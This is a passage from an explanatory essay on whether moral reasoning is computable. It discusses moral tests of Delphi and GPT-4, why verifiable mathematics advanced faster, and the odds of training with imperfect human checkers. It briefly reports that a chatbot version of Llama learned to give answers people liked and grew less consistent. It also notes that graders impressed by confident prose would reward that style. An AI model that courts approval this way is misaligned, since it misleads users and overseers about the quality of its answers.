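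We can test for this difference by changing the case. A competent model should drop the warning if the nurse is measuring water for a vase, but keep it if only the nurse's name changes. Delphi's answers about bears changed when a morally relevant fact changed, which is a point in its favour, while the models that Oh and Demberg tested were sensitive to morally irrelevant labels. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where the paper's co-author May works, reports that the authors consider competence the best evidence that a model will behave reliably at scale. It gives allocating organ transplants as a decision for which this matters.

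### Why mathematics moved faster

In 2026, AI models proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, but they have not settled any moral dispute of similar age. This seems to suggest that moral reasoning is harder to compute than arithmetic, though the models' training could also explain the difference.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Their main concern is whether AI can do AI research. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Which experiment is worth doing and whether a result is interesting are not moral questions, so this gap also exists within non-moral thought.

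Checking matters so much because it lets a model learn from rare successes. Suppose a model solves a type of mathematical problem once in every 100 attempts, and a program can check each solution perfectly. If the model makes 500 attempts, there is a 99.3% chance that at least one is right, and the checker will find it. The training program can then adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely, and repeat this millions of times without a person having to judge the answers.

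Now suppose that the problems are moral ones, that they have right answers, and that a person who is correct nine times in ten checks the answers. Of the 500 attempts, about five will be right and 495 wrong. The person will approve four or five of the right ones, but also about 50 of the wrong ones, so only about one in 12 of the approved answers will be right. Training can still make progress, because the person is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one. But it will be slower, and a person has to read every answer.

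More checkers can help. If three people judge independently and all of them must approve an answer, nearly nine in ten of the approved answers will be right. This costs three times as much and works only if the people make different mistakes. If confident prose impresses all three, the model will learn to write that way. Something similar may have happened to the chatbot version of Llama, which learned to give answers people liked and became less consistent as a result.

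Without a reliable way to check moral answers, engineers have a harder time finding a program that reasons well about morality. The task could still be computable, because a procedure that gives the right answers can exist even if nobody can recognise it. Children also learn about right and wrong without a list of correct answers.

Language is a useful comparison because no program can perfectly check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, yet models became good at language, mainly by learning from text that people had written. This kind of learning can bring a model close to the level of its examples, and a reliable checker can help it go further. That would explain why models have given moral advice that readers rate about as highly as a good columnist's, but have gone beyond the best human work in parts of mathematics. If so, morality is at a disadvantage because it lacks a reliable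 checker, as do much of language and ordinary thought.

### Verdicts, understanding and agency

The test results for Delphi and GPT-4 count against the claims that no program could apply a moral idea to a new case or give advice that thoughtful people find useful. The results don't show that models always reach true verdicts, but people don't always reach them either.

These tests have less bearing on whether models understand what they say. *MoReBench* partly tests whether a model can explain why an act is wrong, one of the abilities Hills counts as moral understanding. But even a perfect score would not answer Searle's Chinese Room argument.

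These tests are even further from measuring moral agency. Véliz's moral zombies would do as well on *MoReBench* as the people they resemble, but she would still deny that they were moral agents. Participants in a study by Aharoni and colleagues called the author of GPT-4's passages virtuous and trustworthy, but most of them thought that undergraduates had written everything they read, so they were judging the character of an imagined person.

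The failures don't show that moral reasoning is beyond computation either. To show that, the sceptic would need a failure that no change of program or training could correct, and Cheung and colleagues traced the biases they found to a particular kind of training. A model that answers no to both versions of a question still gives poor advice, and a hospital would be right not to let it allocate livers.
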